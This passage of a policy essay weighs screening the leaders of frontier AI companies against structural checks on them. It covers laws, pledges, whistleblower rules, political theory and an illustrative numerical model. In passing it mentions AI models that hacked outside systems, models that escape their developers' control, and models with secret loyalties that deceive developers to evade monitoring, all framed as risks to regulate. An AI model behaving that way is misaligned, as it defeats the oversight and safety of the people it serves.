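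Sharing has dangers too, because each additional user might leak or misuse the technology. It may also do little to divide power if one party controls both the presidency and the legislature. Forethought therefore proposes that armed forces buy AI from several companies, so that one compromised supplier could not control everything. It also opposes merging frontier development into a single national project unless this is necessary to reduce other risks. Nobody outside a single leading project would have comparable AI with which to check it.

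### Whether a leader could remove the safeguards

Forethought accepts that a powerful leader could dismantle many of these safeguards, but argues that doing so would take time and attract attention, particularly if the safeguards were cheap to run and their purpose was widely understood. Some would also be beyond one person's control. For example, a government cannot rewrite a supplier's terms of service by itself.

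The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic weakens that example. Anthropic's terms stopped the government from using Claude as it wished, but the government could still turn to a more accommodating supplier. Contract terms would be a stronger check if all the leading developers insisted on the same ones.

Safeguards inside a company depend on who holds the voting power. An executive whom directors can dismiss would have to explain why the logs had stopped recording activity, but a founder with as much voting power as Musk has at SpaceX could replace most of the directors who asked. At such a company, a safeguard would restrain the founder only if an outside body could enforce it.

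### Hadshar's doubts

In an interview with Zershaaneh Qureshi recorded in December 2025, Rose Hadshar, who co-wrote the report, worried that some safeguards might only move power from one group to another. Closer government oversight could make it harder for an AI company's leaders to stage a coup, but easier for officials to misuse the company's AI.

Audits for secret loyalties could have the same effect. Hadshar imagines a well-meaning company that secretly keeps the ability to disable its systems if a government uses them to seize power. An audit that found and removed this ability would also remove a check on the government.

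The example illustrates the problem well but is a poor argument against audits. A company that could secretly disable a country's armed forces would itself be dangerous, and everyone else would have to trust its leaders' motives. A publicly known emergency off-switch, controlled jointly by people from different institutions, could serve the same purpose. Forethought's report suggests off-switches for autonomous weapons, operated by humans and separate from the AI.

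Her objection is stronger against measures that bind only one side. Inspecting companies while leaving the president's AI unexamined would probably shift power towards the president. Requiring both the companies and the president to use AI that obeys the law, and letting the legislature check both, would be less likely to have that effect.

Hadshar also thinks power could become extremely concentrated without a coup. Elections might continue while a few companies and officials used AI to influence which candidates stood and what voters believed. People would find it harder to resist if they no longer had work to withhold. An AI system trained to refuse illegal orders might help with every step, because each could be legal.

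She is unsure what to prioritise, but leans towards measures that would help against several of these dangers at once, such as building AI tools that help people understand what is happening and giving more than one branch of government access to the best systems. Even these could be misused, since a tool that helps citizens coordinate could also help plotters. She does not think the situation is hopeless, partly because the same tools might let a majority organise faster than ever before.

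## Laws and pledges that bind AI companies rather than their leaders

No law or pledge now in force requires a regulator to judge whether someone is fit to run a frontier AI developer. California, New York and Illinois have passed laws about the most capable models, the EU has a code of practice, and six companies signed a joint commitment at the White House in September 2026. These measures cover how companies manage their AI. A few of them could hinder a dangerous chief executive, mostly by creating evidence and protecting employees who report problems.

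### Three state laws

The three state laws use nearly the same definitions. They cover companies that train a model with more than 10^26 computing operations and put the heaviest duties on those with annual revenue above $500 million. The earliest is the California Legislature's *SB-53 Artificial intelligence models* (2025), which requires a large developer to publish and follow a "frontier AI framework" explaining how it identifies and limits catastrophic risks. The company must also summarise its risk assessments whenever it releases a new model, and regularly send the state a confidential summary of any assessment of the risks from models it uses internally.

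| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act) | Illinois (SB 315) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Takes effect | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027, with frameworks and audits from 2028 |
| Deadline for reporting serious incidents | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Whistleblower protection in the law | Yes | No | Yes |
| Yearly independent audit | No | No | Yes |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |

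New York is setting up an office within its Department of Financial Services, which also supervises banks, to administer its law. According to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley, privately held developers must give this office the name of everyone who owns at least 5% of the company or did so in the past five years. Illinois requires a similar list of current owners. Neither law provides for assessing the people named.

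The lists will also omit most of the people who control frontier AI. Meta, Alphabet and SpaceX do not have to provide a list because they are publicly traded, although securities law already makes their largest shareholders public. OpenAI would have to name Microsoft but not Sam Altman, unless he has acquired a large stake since he told Congress he had none.

The Illinois audit is more promising. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* gives auditors access to all the material they reasonably need and bars the auditor and the company from having a financial interest in each other. Auditors must assess the company's internal controls, including whether it has appointed senior people to carry out its framework and given them enough power. A good auditor could discover that a chief executive had sidelined the head of safety. But the company chooses and pays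 the auditor, and it can redact trade secrets and security details from the published report.

Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), an advocacy group, objects in *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance* that no existing law requires a developer's safety practices to be adequate. A company must follow its own framework, but it can rewrite that framework as long as it publishes the change and a justification within 30 days. A chief executive who found a safeguard inconvenient could therefore remove it openly. ARI says each of the three leading developers has retreated from or worked around its own safety commitments in the past two years.

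### How the state laws would treat a dangerous chief executive

The laws define a catastrophic risk as a risk that a single incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. The incident must involve a model giving expert help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human supervision, or escaping the control of its developer or user.

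This definition covers accidents and outside criminals better than an attempt by the chief executive to seize power. A model that obeys the chief executive has not escaped anyone's control. A cyberattack he supervised might not count either, because a human was in charge of it. Tampering with a model is a reportable incident only if it is unauthorised and someone dies or is injured, and at many companies the chief executive could authorise it. No court has tested these readings, but they suggest that lawmakers were not thinking much about chief executives.

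These laws and pledges offer even less protection against a head of state. SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk excludes lawful activity by the federal government, and the law does not apply where it strictly conflicts with a developer's federal contract.

A model's secret loyalty might count as an incident that the company must report, since the laws cover models that deceive their developer to get around its monitoring. A chief executive who had ordered the loyalty would try to prevent the report, but California also accepts reports from the public, so an employee who found out could report it directly to the state.

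The rule against misleading statements could be more useful. It bars large developers from making materially false claims about catastrophic risks or about whether they are following their frameworks, unless the claims are reasonable and made in good faith. If a chief executive announced that a model had passed a safety test it failed, the attorney general could sue the company. A court's finding would give the directors the kind of simple, checkable evidence that OpenAI's board lacked in 2023.

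The penalty would fall on the AI company, though, and its chief executive could keep his job, whereas the British regulator banned Jes Staley of Barclays personally. The penalty for a first offence would be at most $1 million, which is 0.2% of the revenue of the smallest company that counts as a large developer.

### Background checks in the European code

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, comes closest to examining individuals. Companies can sign it to show that they comply with the AI Act. Its chapter on safety and security commits signatories to run background checks on employees and contractors who can access a model's unreleased parameters (the numbers that make up the model) or the systems that control that access, and to train staff to recognise insider threats.

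A chief executive with that kind of access would presumably need a check too, but the company carries out the check and decides what it covers. The company would probably look for criminal convictions or ties to foreign governments, not cruelty. The check would be most useful for a new security chief or research director, who has less influence than the chief executive over the people running it.

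The code also expects a company to make a board-level body responsible for overseeing the largest risks, and not to retaliate against workers who report those risks to the EU's AI Office. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the whole code. xAI signed only the safety chapter. Meta refused to sign, so it has to show in another way that it complies with the Act.

European penalties are much larger than American ones. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to fine developers of general-purpose models up to 3% of their worldwide turnover, or €15 million if that is higher. A company with sales of $100 billion could be fined up to $3 billion. A fine of that size might persuade directors and investors to act against a chief executive whose conduct had caused it, unless he controlled the votes.

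### The Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities

Donald Trump and six executives signed the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities on September 29, 2026, after a series of incidents in which AI models had broken into outside computer systems. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, names the executives as Sundar Pichai of Google, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Elon Musk of xAI, Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia, and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president. They agreed that companies training and deploying frontier models should have:

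1. internal controls that monitor what the models can do and whether they behave as intended
2. an internal team that checks whether those controls work
3. an independent outside auditor or evaluator who checks the same thing
4. an independent committee of directors that receives reports from all of these people and makes sure that the company fixes any problems

The first two would do little to restrain a chief executive, who can usually dismiss the staff involved. An outside auditor is harder to intimidate but still depends on the company for access and fees. The committee is the most valuable part because it lets safety staff and auditors report to directors without going through the chief executive. If OpenAI's directors had received such reports in 2022, Helen Toner might not have had to ask for documents to learn which features of GPT-4 the safety panel had approved.

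A board committee has no more power than the board itself. Zuckerberg and Musk have promised to accept oversight by directors they can replace. Anthropic and OpenAI could fill such a committee with people the chief executive cannot remove, so the same promise would constrain their chief executives more.

The commitment has no penalties and nobody to enforce it. Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that Trump called it "morally binding" and praised the companies' "tremendous self-policing". The text, quoted in Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026), makes every company "responsible for developing its own technology safely". This principle is reasonable for a company with a conscientious leader, but it doesn't protect against a malevolent one.

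Londono (2026), in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, a post from the libertarian Cato Institute, welcomes the commitment as in many ways a positive step towards self-regulation but thinks it leaves questions unanswered. Alex Pascal of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center told NPR that only legal liability, regulation and an end to the race between developers would reduce the danger. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, notes that the document leaves room for later laws and that Amodei called it only "a start". Pascal has the better argument on restraining leaders, since a chief executive who broke the commitment would face no formal consequence.

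### Government control over releases

The federal government had already begun to influence which models companies could release. In June 2026 Trump signed an order that set up national security checks on the most advanced models for up to a month before release, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Trump signs an executive order to vet top AI models* (2026). Participation was voluntary, but that same month the administration restricted access to Anthropic's most capable models and asked OpenAI to hold back GPT-5.6.

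Dean Ball, a former White House adviser who was about to join OpenAI, argued in Hyperdimensional's *What Should Be Done* that the supposedly voluntary programme was compulsory licensing. He thought nobody, including the administration, knew what a company had to do to get approval. He also complained that senior officials had dismissed the new head of the government's AI testing centre within days of his appointment, so the people assessing the models had little job security.

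Officials agreed a more detailed framework with the main developers in August but did not publish it. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy* (Nolan, 2026) reports that companies may submit a model for up to 30 days before release, and that officials want it as close to finished as possible. By then a chief executive might have been using the model inside the company for months. Demis Hassabis's proposed standards body has the same weakness.

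During the review, the company would reportedly keep the model in a secure environment, log all access to it and limit its own employees' use of it. If those limits also applied to the chief executive, this would be one of the few measures that restricted his access to a powerful model. However, the restriction would last a month at most, and he could avoid it by not submitting the model.

The June restrictions show that the government can stop a release quickly, even without a clear law behind it. This power would be useful against a reckless company, but dangerous if a president wanted to punish an executive who had criticised him or keep the best models for himself, because outsiders cannot check a decision against unpublished rules. Hyperdimensional argues that bad outcomes become more likely if only a few groups can use frontier AI, since those groups will probably already be powerful.

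### Outside evaluators and compulsory testimony

Amodei has proposed giving outside evaluators access to AI companies similar to what employees have. Most evaluators now see only the finished model and the documents the company chooses to share. Evaluators who could read internal messages and follow a model's training would be much more likely to notice if the chief executive had demanded a version without safeguards, or if a failed test had been removed from a report. Unlike employees, they would not own shares in the company or hope for promotion.

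They would be little better than consultants if they could report their findings only to the chief executive, or if that executive could end their access. They would need a right to contact the board and a regulator, and the company would have to tell both if it shut them out. They would also have to examine people's conduct as well as the safety of models.

Ball proposes regulating the whole company instead of each model, because much of the risk comes from internal use and from decisions managers make long before a release. Private auditors licensed by the government would check whether a company followed its safety plan and how it governed the use of AI to build better AI. Companies might need an auditor's certificate to operate, or might receive protection from lawsuits if they obtained one. Ball prefers private auditors because government agencies struggle to match the salaries and speed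 of AI companies.

ARI replies that a market of independent auditors does not exist yet, so the government should do the audits at first and always make the final decision. That seems right for a dangerous chief executive, because a private auditor can refuse a certificate but only a government could suspend the company's right to train models. Ball is probably also right that the government will need outside specialists to find the evidence.

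The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which protects consumers, already has the power to question executives. In October 2026, CBS News reported that the FTC was investigating possible breaches of consumer protection law ("FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents"). Axios reported later that month that the agency had demanded testimony from Anthropic's executives and that people at other AI companies had received similar demands ("The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe").

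Compulsory testimony has advantages over a personality test because lying can be a crime and investigators can check the answers against company records. The FTC mainly polices unfair or deceptive business practices. It could pursue a company that promised the public an independent safety committee and never set one up, but it has little authority over a leader who treats people cruelly without lying.

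The Federal Trade Commission can sometimes bind a leader personally. In 2022 it accused the alcohol delivery company Drizly and its chief executive, James Cory Rellas, of security failures that exposed the data of about 2.5 million people. The resulting order requires Rellas to set up a security programme at certain companies he may run in future. A similar order could impose requirements on the head of an AI company that continue to apply in a new job, but it would not bar that person from running a company.

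### Employees who report problems

Employees are often the first to learn that a leader is hiding something. SB 53 protects those whose job includes assessing or managing the risk of serious safety incidents. Their company may not punish them for telling the state attorney general, a federal authority or a manager that the company has broken the law or poses a specific and substantial danger of catastrophe. If an employee shows that a report contributed to their dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway. The law firm Wilson Sonsini points out that employees can sue the company themselves and recover their lawyers' fees.

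Large developers must also let these employees report anonymously within the company and must pass the reports to officers and directors every quarter. If a report accuses an officer or director, the company must not pass it to that person. This rule covers a chief executive under suspicion, although an ally on the board could still tell him. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* describes the same exclusion in the Illinois law. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) presents the anonymous channel as an improvement on California's law, but California already required one. New York relies on its general whistleblower law.

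The protections have large gaps. Engineers outside the safety teams are covered only by the older California law, which protects employees who report a breach of the law. Neither they nor the safety teams get special protection for telling the board that the chief executive enjoys humiliating people or lies about matters unrelated to safety. Colleagues might notice this behaviour years before the company breaks any AI law.

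Even a warning about safety may not meet the threshold for legal protection. On the day of the White House signing, the New York Times reported that OpenAI's executives had dismissed internal warnings about security months before the company's models hacked outside systems. The employees who gave those warnings had told their superiors, as most companies ask. If they had gone to the state instead, the law would have protected them only if they reasonably believed that OpenAI had broken SB 53 or that the danger could reach the scale of 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage.

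### Employees who resign

Others have left and spoken publicly. "AISN #81" (Center for AI Safety, September 2026) reported that the researcher Jacob Coxon had resigned from Anthropic, warning that AI could cause human extinction and that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was acting responsibly. David Robinson, who led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, had also left by early October and called the company's culture "broken", according to "OpenAI Safety Report Leader Resigns..." (Digital Market Reports, October 2026). OpenAI replied that it was strengthening its controls and that it slows down when it needs to. Both men criticised how companies behave, but neither resignation is evidence that a particular leader is malevolent.

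Employees who leave can be freer to speak, but companies have sometimes tried to stop them. Until 2024, OpenAI's exit agreements let it threaten to take back departing employees' shares unless they promised never to criticise it. OpenAI dropped the practice after journalists exposed it, and Altman said the company had never taken anyone's shares back. SB 53 now forbids contracts that stop safety staff from reporting dangers to the authorities. The law does not mention former employees, so it is less clear how well it protects people who resign before reporting.

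In October 2026, Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern AI, went further in "If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies". A mass departure of safety staff would embarrass these companies and might make it harder for them to recruit. It would also deprive them of skills they use to make more powerful models acceptable to customers and governments.

The objection is that resignations remove people who restrain the company from inside. If the most cautious tenth of the staff resign, the remaining employees will on average be more willing to carry out a bad order, and the chief executive can choose the replacements. The whistleblower laws make this loss more serious because they give the strongest protection to safety staff, the employees Bengio wants to resign.

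When the danger is a malevolent leader, staying seems better for anyone who can still see important evidence or refuse an important request. Someone whose warnings are ignored, and whose name makes the company look safer than it is, has much less reason to stay. Resigning one at a time is probably the least effective course, since the company can replace each person. OpenAI's employees brought Altman back in 2023 by threatening to leave together, and safety staff who distrusted a chief executive could use the same threat to demand an independent investigation.

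## Selecting better leaders compared with limiting every leader

Nobody has compared vetting leaders with limiting them at similar organisations, so the evidence comes from cases that differ in many other ways.

### The cases side by side

| Case | Who judged | Evidence | Was the person at the top covered? | Who could enforce the result | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rent-A-Center promotions | The employer | A psychiatric questionnaire | No | The employer | A court ruled the test illegal |
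| Nuclear power plants | An official at each plant | Records, referees, a psychological test, yearly reviews | Only if their access or duties required it | The plant, under federal rules | Serious sabotage is rare, but the test's contribution is unknown |
| Nuclear weapons staff | Certifying officials | Records and interviews | Not the president | The military | Thousands of removals, though some unfit people stayed |
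| Bruce Ivins | Background investigators | Psychiatric history that nobody followed up | No, he was a researcher | The Army | He kept his access for years |
| Robert Oppenheimer | Security officers in 1943, a federal commission in 1954 | Communist associations and, in 1954, a lie to security officers | Yes, in 1943 | General Groves, then the commission | Cleared, then excluded |
| Sam Altman's clearance | Nobody reached a finding | Dealings with foreign governments | Yes | The government, but only over access to secrets | He withdrew and kept his job |
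| Jes Staley at Barclays | A regulator, then a tribunal | Emails that contradicted a letter | Yes | The regulator | Banned almost six years after the letter |
| Silvio Berlusconi's bank shares | Italian and European regulators | A conviction for tax fraud | Yes, as an owner | The regulators, subject to the courts | Courts overturned their decisions |
| OpenAI in 2023 | The board | Colleagues' memos and messages | Yes | The board on paper, staff and investors in practice | Altman returned within five days |
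| SpaceX | Nobody | None | No, directors cannot dismiss Musk | Mainly Musk, through his votes | Untested |
| Anthropic's trust | Trustees and the directors they elect | Mostly what the company tells them | Yes, through the directors | Four of seven directors | Untested |

These cases overrepresent failures, because failures lead to inquiries and lawsuits, while a nuclear plant that turns away a dangerous applicant gets no press coverage. Screening may therefore work better than it appears from this list.

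The people who had to enforce judgements of character tended to set them aside when they needed the person being judged. Groves needed Oppenheimer in 1943 and overruled the security officers. Many OpenAI employees stood to lose a lucrative share sale if Altman stayed away. By 1954 the American government could manage without Oppenheimer, and it excluded him partly over a lie that officials had known about for years. This is a bad sign for frontier AI, where a dangerous leader may also be very hard to replace.

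The British regulator did not depend on Staley and could ban him without winning a vote at Barclays. Even so, he had left the bank long before the ban.

### Hume's knaves and Madison's rivals

The classic case for limiting every leader is David Hume's *Of the Independency of Parliament* (1741), which endorsed the maxim that anyone designing a government should suppose every man "a knave" who cares only about his private interest. Hume called the maxim true in politics but "false in fact". He argued that a sense of honour restrains people much less when they act for a party than when they act as individuals, because their own side will approve of whatever helps it.

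The same thing could happen at an AI company. A researcher who would never hide a failed safety test for personal gain might hide one to keep the company ahead of a rival, and colleagues might be grateful. A test for malevolent traits would not prevent this, because the people involved might not have any.

But Hume's own example also relied on good people. The House of Commons of his day could have taken all the king's powers by refusing him money. Hume thought it held back because the king had many well-paid offices to give to its members, and those who accepted them, together with the "honest and disinterested part of the house", could outvote anyone who wanted to take those powers.

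Hume also thought that checks work less predictably on one person than on an assembly. Large assemblies are roughly alike in the average ability and virtue of their members, but a king or minister may be unusually ambitious or weak. The same power may therefore be safe with one ruler and too great for another. The head of a frontier developer is more like a king than an assembly, so the leader's character still matters even if the checks are good.

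Alexander Hamilton later borrowed the maxim from Hume, and James Madison applied it to the design of government. In *The Federalist 51* (1788), Madison argued that each branch needs both the legal power and a personal motive to resist the others: "Ambition must be made to counteract ambition." The members of each branch should therefore have as little say as possible in appointing members of the others, and should not depend on them for pay.

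Many of the checks on AI companies fail this test. Musk chooses most of the SpaceX directors who are supposed to oversee him. Under the Illinois law, a developer chooses and pays its own auditor. Altman helped pick the directors who oversaw the review of his conduct. Bank regulators do better because no bank's chief executive appoints them.

Madison made an exception for judges. Because they need special qualifications, he thought they should be chosen in whatever way best finds qualified people. He expected permanent tenure to soon remove any feeling of dependence on whoever had appointed them. Anthropic's trustees also need special knowledge, but they serve one-year terms. They choose their own successors, which makes them resemble the "self appointed authority" that Madison considered a precarious protection. Such a body can resist a powerful majority, but it may not take the right side.

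Freese (2026), in *Safety Cannot Depend on CEO Character*, applies this tradition to AI. Nobody relies on a food company's chief executive to care personally about salmonella. A responsible leader can leave or change their mind, and investors can demand something different. This is a good argument about turnover, because a character check protects a company only while the person who passed it stays in charge.

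Distrust of one leader can lead to a proposal that would limit any leader. The AI researcher Gary Marcus (2026), a longstanding critic of Altman, suggested outside review of Altman's decisions, such as whether to release a model that could enable a massive cyberattack. A rule requiring such a review would also apply to Altman's successor, and it would be worth having even if Marcus were wrong about Altman.

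Freese goes further and writes that good governance begins where people "stop needing good people to be in charge". That seems too strong, because people have to carry out the review, and Hume's account of parliament suggests that at least some of them must be honest.

### Fearon's argument for selection

The political scientist James Fearon made an influential argument for selecting better leaders in *Electoral Accountability and the Control of Politicians* (1999). He calls one person accountable to another if the first is supposed to act on the second's behalf and the second can reward or punish the first. Voters can use elections to punish bad performance or to choose whoever seems likely to govern best. In his model, where some politicians are better types than others, voters do better by selecting good types.

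Suppose voters promise to remove any governor whose record falls below some standard. If a governor just misses it but the challenger looks even worse, sensible voters will keep the governor. Politicians can predict this, which weakens the threat of removal from the beginning.

A board that threatens to dismiss a dishonest chief executive has the same difficulty, because once the directors discover a lie, they have to ask whether the company would be better off without that person. At OpenAI, Mira Murati supplied evidence against Sam Altman and then signed the letter demanding his return. A chief executive who expects to be indispensable has little reason to fear dismissal, so it is worth choosing one carefully at the start.

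Fearon's model gives only limited support to the original screening proposal. His voters learn about politicians by watching how they perform, which supports careful study of a leader's record more than it supports a test for psychopathy. They also get another election after a bad choice, but nobody would get a second chance to choose if a malevolent leader gained permanent control through AI. The other shareholders of SpaceX also lack the power, which voters in the model always have, to replace the incumbent.

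Both strategies have a role in more recent theory. In *Replacement and Reputation*, Kartik, Lipnowski and Pei (2025) model politicians who are either good types, who always make an effort, or opportunists, who may not. They find that voters can always get good results in the long run. Where conditions favour incentives, the threat of replacement can keep opportunists working hard, though it does not always do so. Under other conditions, nothing fully disciplines the opportunists, and voters get good results by replacing them. The finding concerns the long run, so it offers limited comfort to anyone worried about the next few years of AI.

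The two strategies can also interfere with each other. *Accountability and Information in Elections* (Ashworth, Bueno de Mesquita and Friedenberg, 2017) shows that stronger incentives may make it harder for voters to learn what a politician is like. Similarly, if independent auditors read every log at an AI company, a ruthless chief executive might behave as well as a conscientious one for years. If the logging then failed, the directors would know very little about the ruthless one's character. The logs are still worth keeping because good behaviour is valuable in itself, but a clean record under close supervision is not strong evidence of good character. Directors may learn more from how a leader treats people when no rule applies.

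### When controls weaken good motives

Rules that assume people are selfish may also make them behave more selfishly. *Policies Designed for Self-Interested Citizens May Undermine “The Moral Sentiments”* (Bowles, 2008) reviewed 41 experiments and found that material incentives often weakened people's ethical motives. In one real-world case, six day-care centres in Haifa began to fine parents who collected their children late. Parents were then late twice as often, and this continued after the centres dropped the fine 12 weeks later. The parents may have come to see lateness as something they could buy.

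Distrust can have a similar effect. In one experiment, people playing employers could set a minimum level of production or leave the choice to their workers. Workers produced less when the employer set a minimum, and most said afterwards that they saw it as a sign of distrust. Employers who set a low minimum earned half as much as those who set none.

The effect of a control also depends on who benefits from it. In another experiment, investors gave money to a partner, said how much they wanted back, and could threaten a fine if they got less. The threat reduced repayments by 8% when the investor asked for an equal split of the gains, and by 38% when the investor tried to keep most of them. Bowles also found that punishment by people with nothing to gain from it often strengthened good behaviour. A safety rule from an independent regulator may therefore do less harm to people's motives than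 the same rule from a government department trying to get a better deal from the company.

Some rules encourage good conduct by protecting people who already want to behave well. Bowles describes students in Japan who cooperated more in a group task when they knew that anyone who didn't cooperate would face punishment, even though this did not change their own rewards. They apparently wanted to cooperate but did not want others to exploit them. Careful AI developers might likewise be willing to slow down for safety if they were sure their rivals would have to as well.

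Outside the laboratory, the evidence is less clear. *Trusting Constitutions* (Frey, Stutzer and Benz, 2001) compared tax evasion across Swiss cantons in 1965, 1970 and 1978. In cantons where citizens had the most direct say in political decisions, the share of income that people hid from the tax authorities was 7.7 percentage points below average, after allowing for tax rates, audits and several other factors. Frey and colleagues conclude that people obey rules more willingly when they help make them, but the more democratic cantons could also have had more public-spirited residents to begin with.

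Moderately strong controls may be worse than either weak or strong ones. Bohnet, Frey and Huck developed a model in which people keep their agreements when enforcement is strong or weak, but not when it is moderate, and an experiment supported the model's prediction about trustworthiness. Weak enforcement forces people to choose partners they can trust, so trustworthy people do well. If the same is true of AI companies, a safety committee with limited powers could make directors less careful about whom they appoint without being strong enough to stop a bad appointee.

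This evidence is a good reason to design checks carefully, but not to abandon them. It mostly concerns ordinary people and small sums of money. A person who enjoys cruelty has few good motives for a rule to weaken, so the harm falls mainly on decent leaders and their staff. Frey and colleagues mention a common defence of strict rules, that lawmakers should plan for the worst people and not the average citizen because the worst people do so much damage. That defence is much stronger for frontier AI than for late parents.

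### An example with invented numbers

An example with invented numbers can illustrate how much a protection's effect depends on who it covers and whether a leader can switch it off. Suppose 5% of candidates to lead AI developers are dangerous, and each dangerous leader tries once to misuse the company's AI. With no protection, 5% of leaders would succeed.

Suppose that 50 of 1,000 candidates are dangerous, and that a screen catches 60% of them but wrongly rejects 10% of the others. The screen rejects 30 dangerous candidates and 95 harmless ones. Of the 875 who remain, 20, or about 2.3%, are dangerous.

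But founders may never go through the screen. Suppose they hold 60% of the control over frontier AI and 5% of them are dangerous, while screened leaders hold the other 40% and 2.3% of them are dangerous. Dangerous leaders would then hold, on average, about 3.9% of the control (60% of 5% plus 40% of 2.3%).

Suppose instead that nobody screens the candidates, but a structural check stops 70% of attempts, whoever makes them. Only 30% of the original 5% would succeed, which is 1.5%. If leaders can disable the check half the time, it stops only 35% of attempts, and the figure rises to 3.25%.

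| Protection | Share of leaders who succeed in misusing AI |
|---|---|
| None | 5% |
| Screen that covers everyone | 2.3% |
| Screen that misses founders | 3.9% |
| Perfect screen that misses founders | 3% |
| Check that nobody can disable | 1.5% |
| Check that leaders can disable half the time | 3.25% |
| Screen that misses founders, plus a check that leaders can disable half the time | 2.5% |

A perfect screen would still leave 3% if it missed the founders, while the crude test would leave 2.3% if it covered everyone. With these numbers, a law requiring founders to take the crude test would achieve more than perfecting a test given only to job applicants.

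The equivalent problem for the structural check is its independence from leaders, who may be able to disable it. The check beats the universal screen only if leaders can disable it less than about 22% of the time, but it beats the screen that misses founders as long as that figure is below about 69%. A check that depends on the chief executive's goodwill may therefore be less useful than imperfect vetting by someone outside the company.

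The table also gives some support to using both protections. Even when each has a serious gap, the two together work better than either alone, provided that leaders who get past the screen are no better than others at disabling the check.

### What the example leaves out

The check looks better than the screen partly because it stops 70% of attempts, while the screen catches 60% of dangerous candidates. Nobody has measured either rate for AI companies, so these figures don't show that checks are better than screening.

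Both rates probably overstate the protection, because dangerous people would try hardest to beat the screen or disable the check. They could also attempt misuse more than once. If each attempt had an independent 30% chance of success, a dangerous leader who tried three times would have a 66% chance of succeeding at least once, and the 1.5% figure would rise to about 3.3%.

The example also treats people as either dangerous or harmless from the start. Forethought worries about people who would seize power only if it became easy. Screening at hiring would miss them, but limits on every leader might stop them.

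However, a leader can cause harm without breaking any rule. A check designed to stop power grabs would not stop a leader who stayed within the law but ignored suffering. This may be the best remaining argument for selection, because the head of an AI company makes many decisions that no rule anticipates.

The comparison also leaves out that some of the 95 harmless people whom the screen rejects might have been unusually careful leaders, and that the check slows down everyone's legitimate work.

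These chances are for a single leader. If 20 such leaders acted independently, the chance that at least one succeeded would be about 26% at 1.5% each and about 55% at 3.9% each. Reducing the number of people who could do irreversible harm might matter as much as judging or limiting each of them.

### The people who run the checks

Rules need people to enforce them, which those who distrust character tests sometimes overlook. Someone must read the logs, refuse the improper request or tell the regulator. Madison's solution is to give these people a selfish reason to resist, but this fails if everyone's interests align, as they mostly did at OpenAI in 2023.

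Madison also worried that an executive with an absolute veto over laws might be too timid to use it in ordinary times and might abuse it in a crisis. Similarly, members of the safety committee that can block OpenAI's releases might hesitate to delay a popular product, or they might use their power to help a rival or an ally.

Selection therefore matters for overseers as well as leaders, and overseers are easier to screen. Someone usually has to appoint an auditor or safety director, unlike a founder who already controls the company. Employers can check candidates' past conduct before giving them access, as American nuclear plants do with the psychologists and file handlers who run their screening. A company whose founder cannot be screened could still have carefully chosen overseers, as long as the founder did not choose them.

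### Who vets the screeners

The job of deciding who may lead an AI company would carry great influence over AI, so it would attract some of the people it was meant to exclude. Althaus and Baumann also note that people are too eager to see their political opponents as malevolent and tend to overlook the misdeeds of their own side. An honest screener could therefore make biased decisions without realising it.

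A screen captured by a malevolent official can be worse than no screen. The official could reject honest candidates and approve allies, which could raise the share of dangerous leaders well above the original 5%. A captured check more often leaves people roughly as exposed as they were without it, although a captured veto is an exception. The risk of capture is a good reason to limit what screeners can do alone. For example, they might be able to suspend someone for a few weeks but need a court's approval for anything longer.

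Adding a second board to vet the first wouldn't solve the problem, because someone would then have to vet the second. But a panel can be safer than its individual members. If 5% of qualified people were dangerous and a lottery picked three of them, the chance that at least two were dangerous would be only about 0.7%. This figure holds only if the members are chosen independently. If one president or chief executive picked all three, the panel would be little safer than a single screener.

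Althaus and Baumann mention lotteries for political office. People chosen by lot are as likely to be malevolent as the population they come from, which may be an improvement if fierce competition favours the ruthless. A lottery would be a strange way to choose the head of an AI company, but it suits a screening panel better because nobody could campaign for a seat or fill the panel with friends. The pool would still need minimum qualifications, and whoever set them could try to exclude critics.

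Elections would make screeners answerable to the public. Maskin and Tirole's *The Politician and the Judge* shows that re-election lets the public screen and discipline officials, but can also lead officials to pander to public opinion and give too little weight to minorities. An elected panel might approve a popular founder despite a troubling record, or reject an awkward one who had done nothing wrong. Members would have less reason to pander if they served a single long term, had a salary that neither the industry nor the president could cut, and had to publish their reasons. A court could then correct their mistakes, and could do so more easily if they had ruled on a leader's conduct rather than character.
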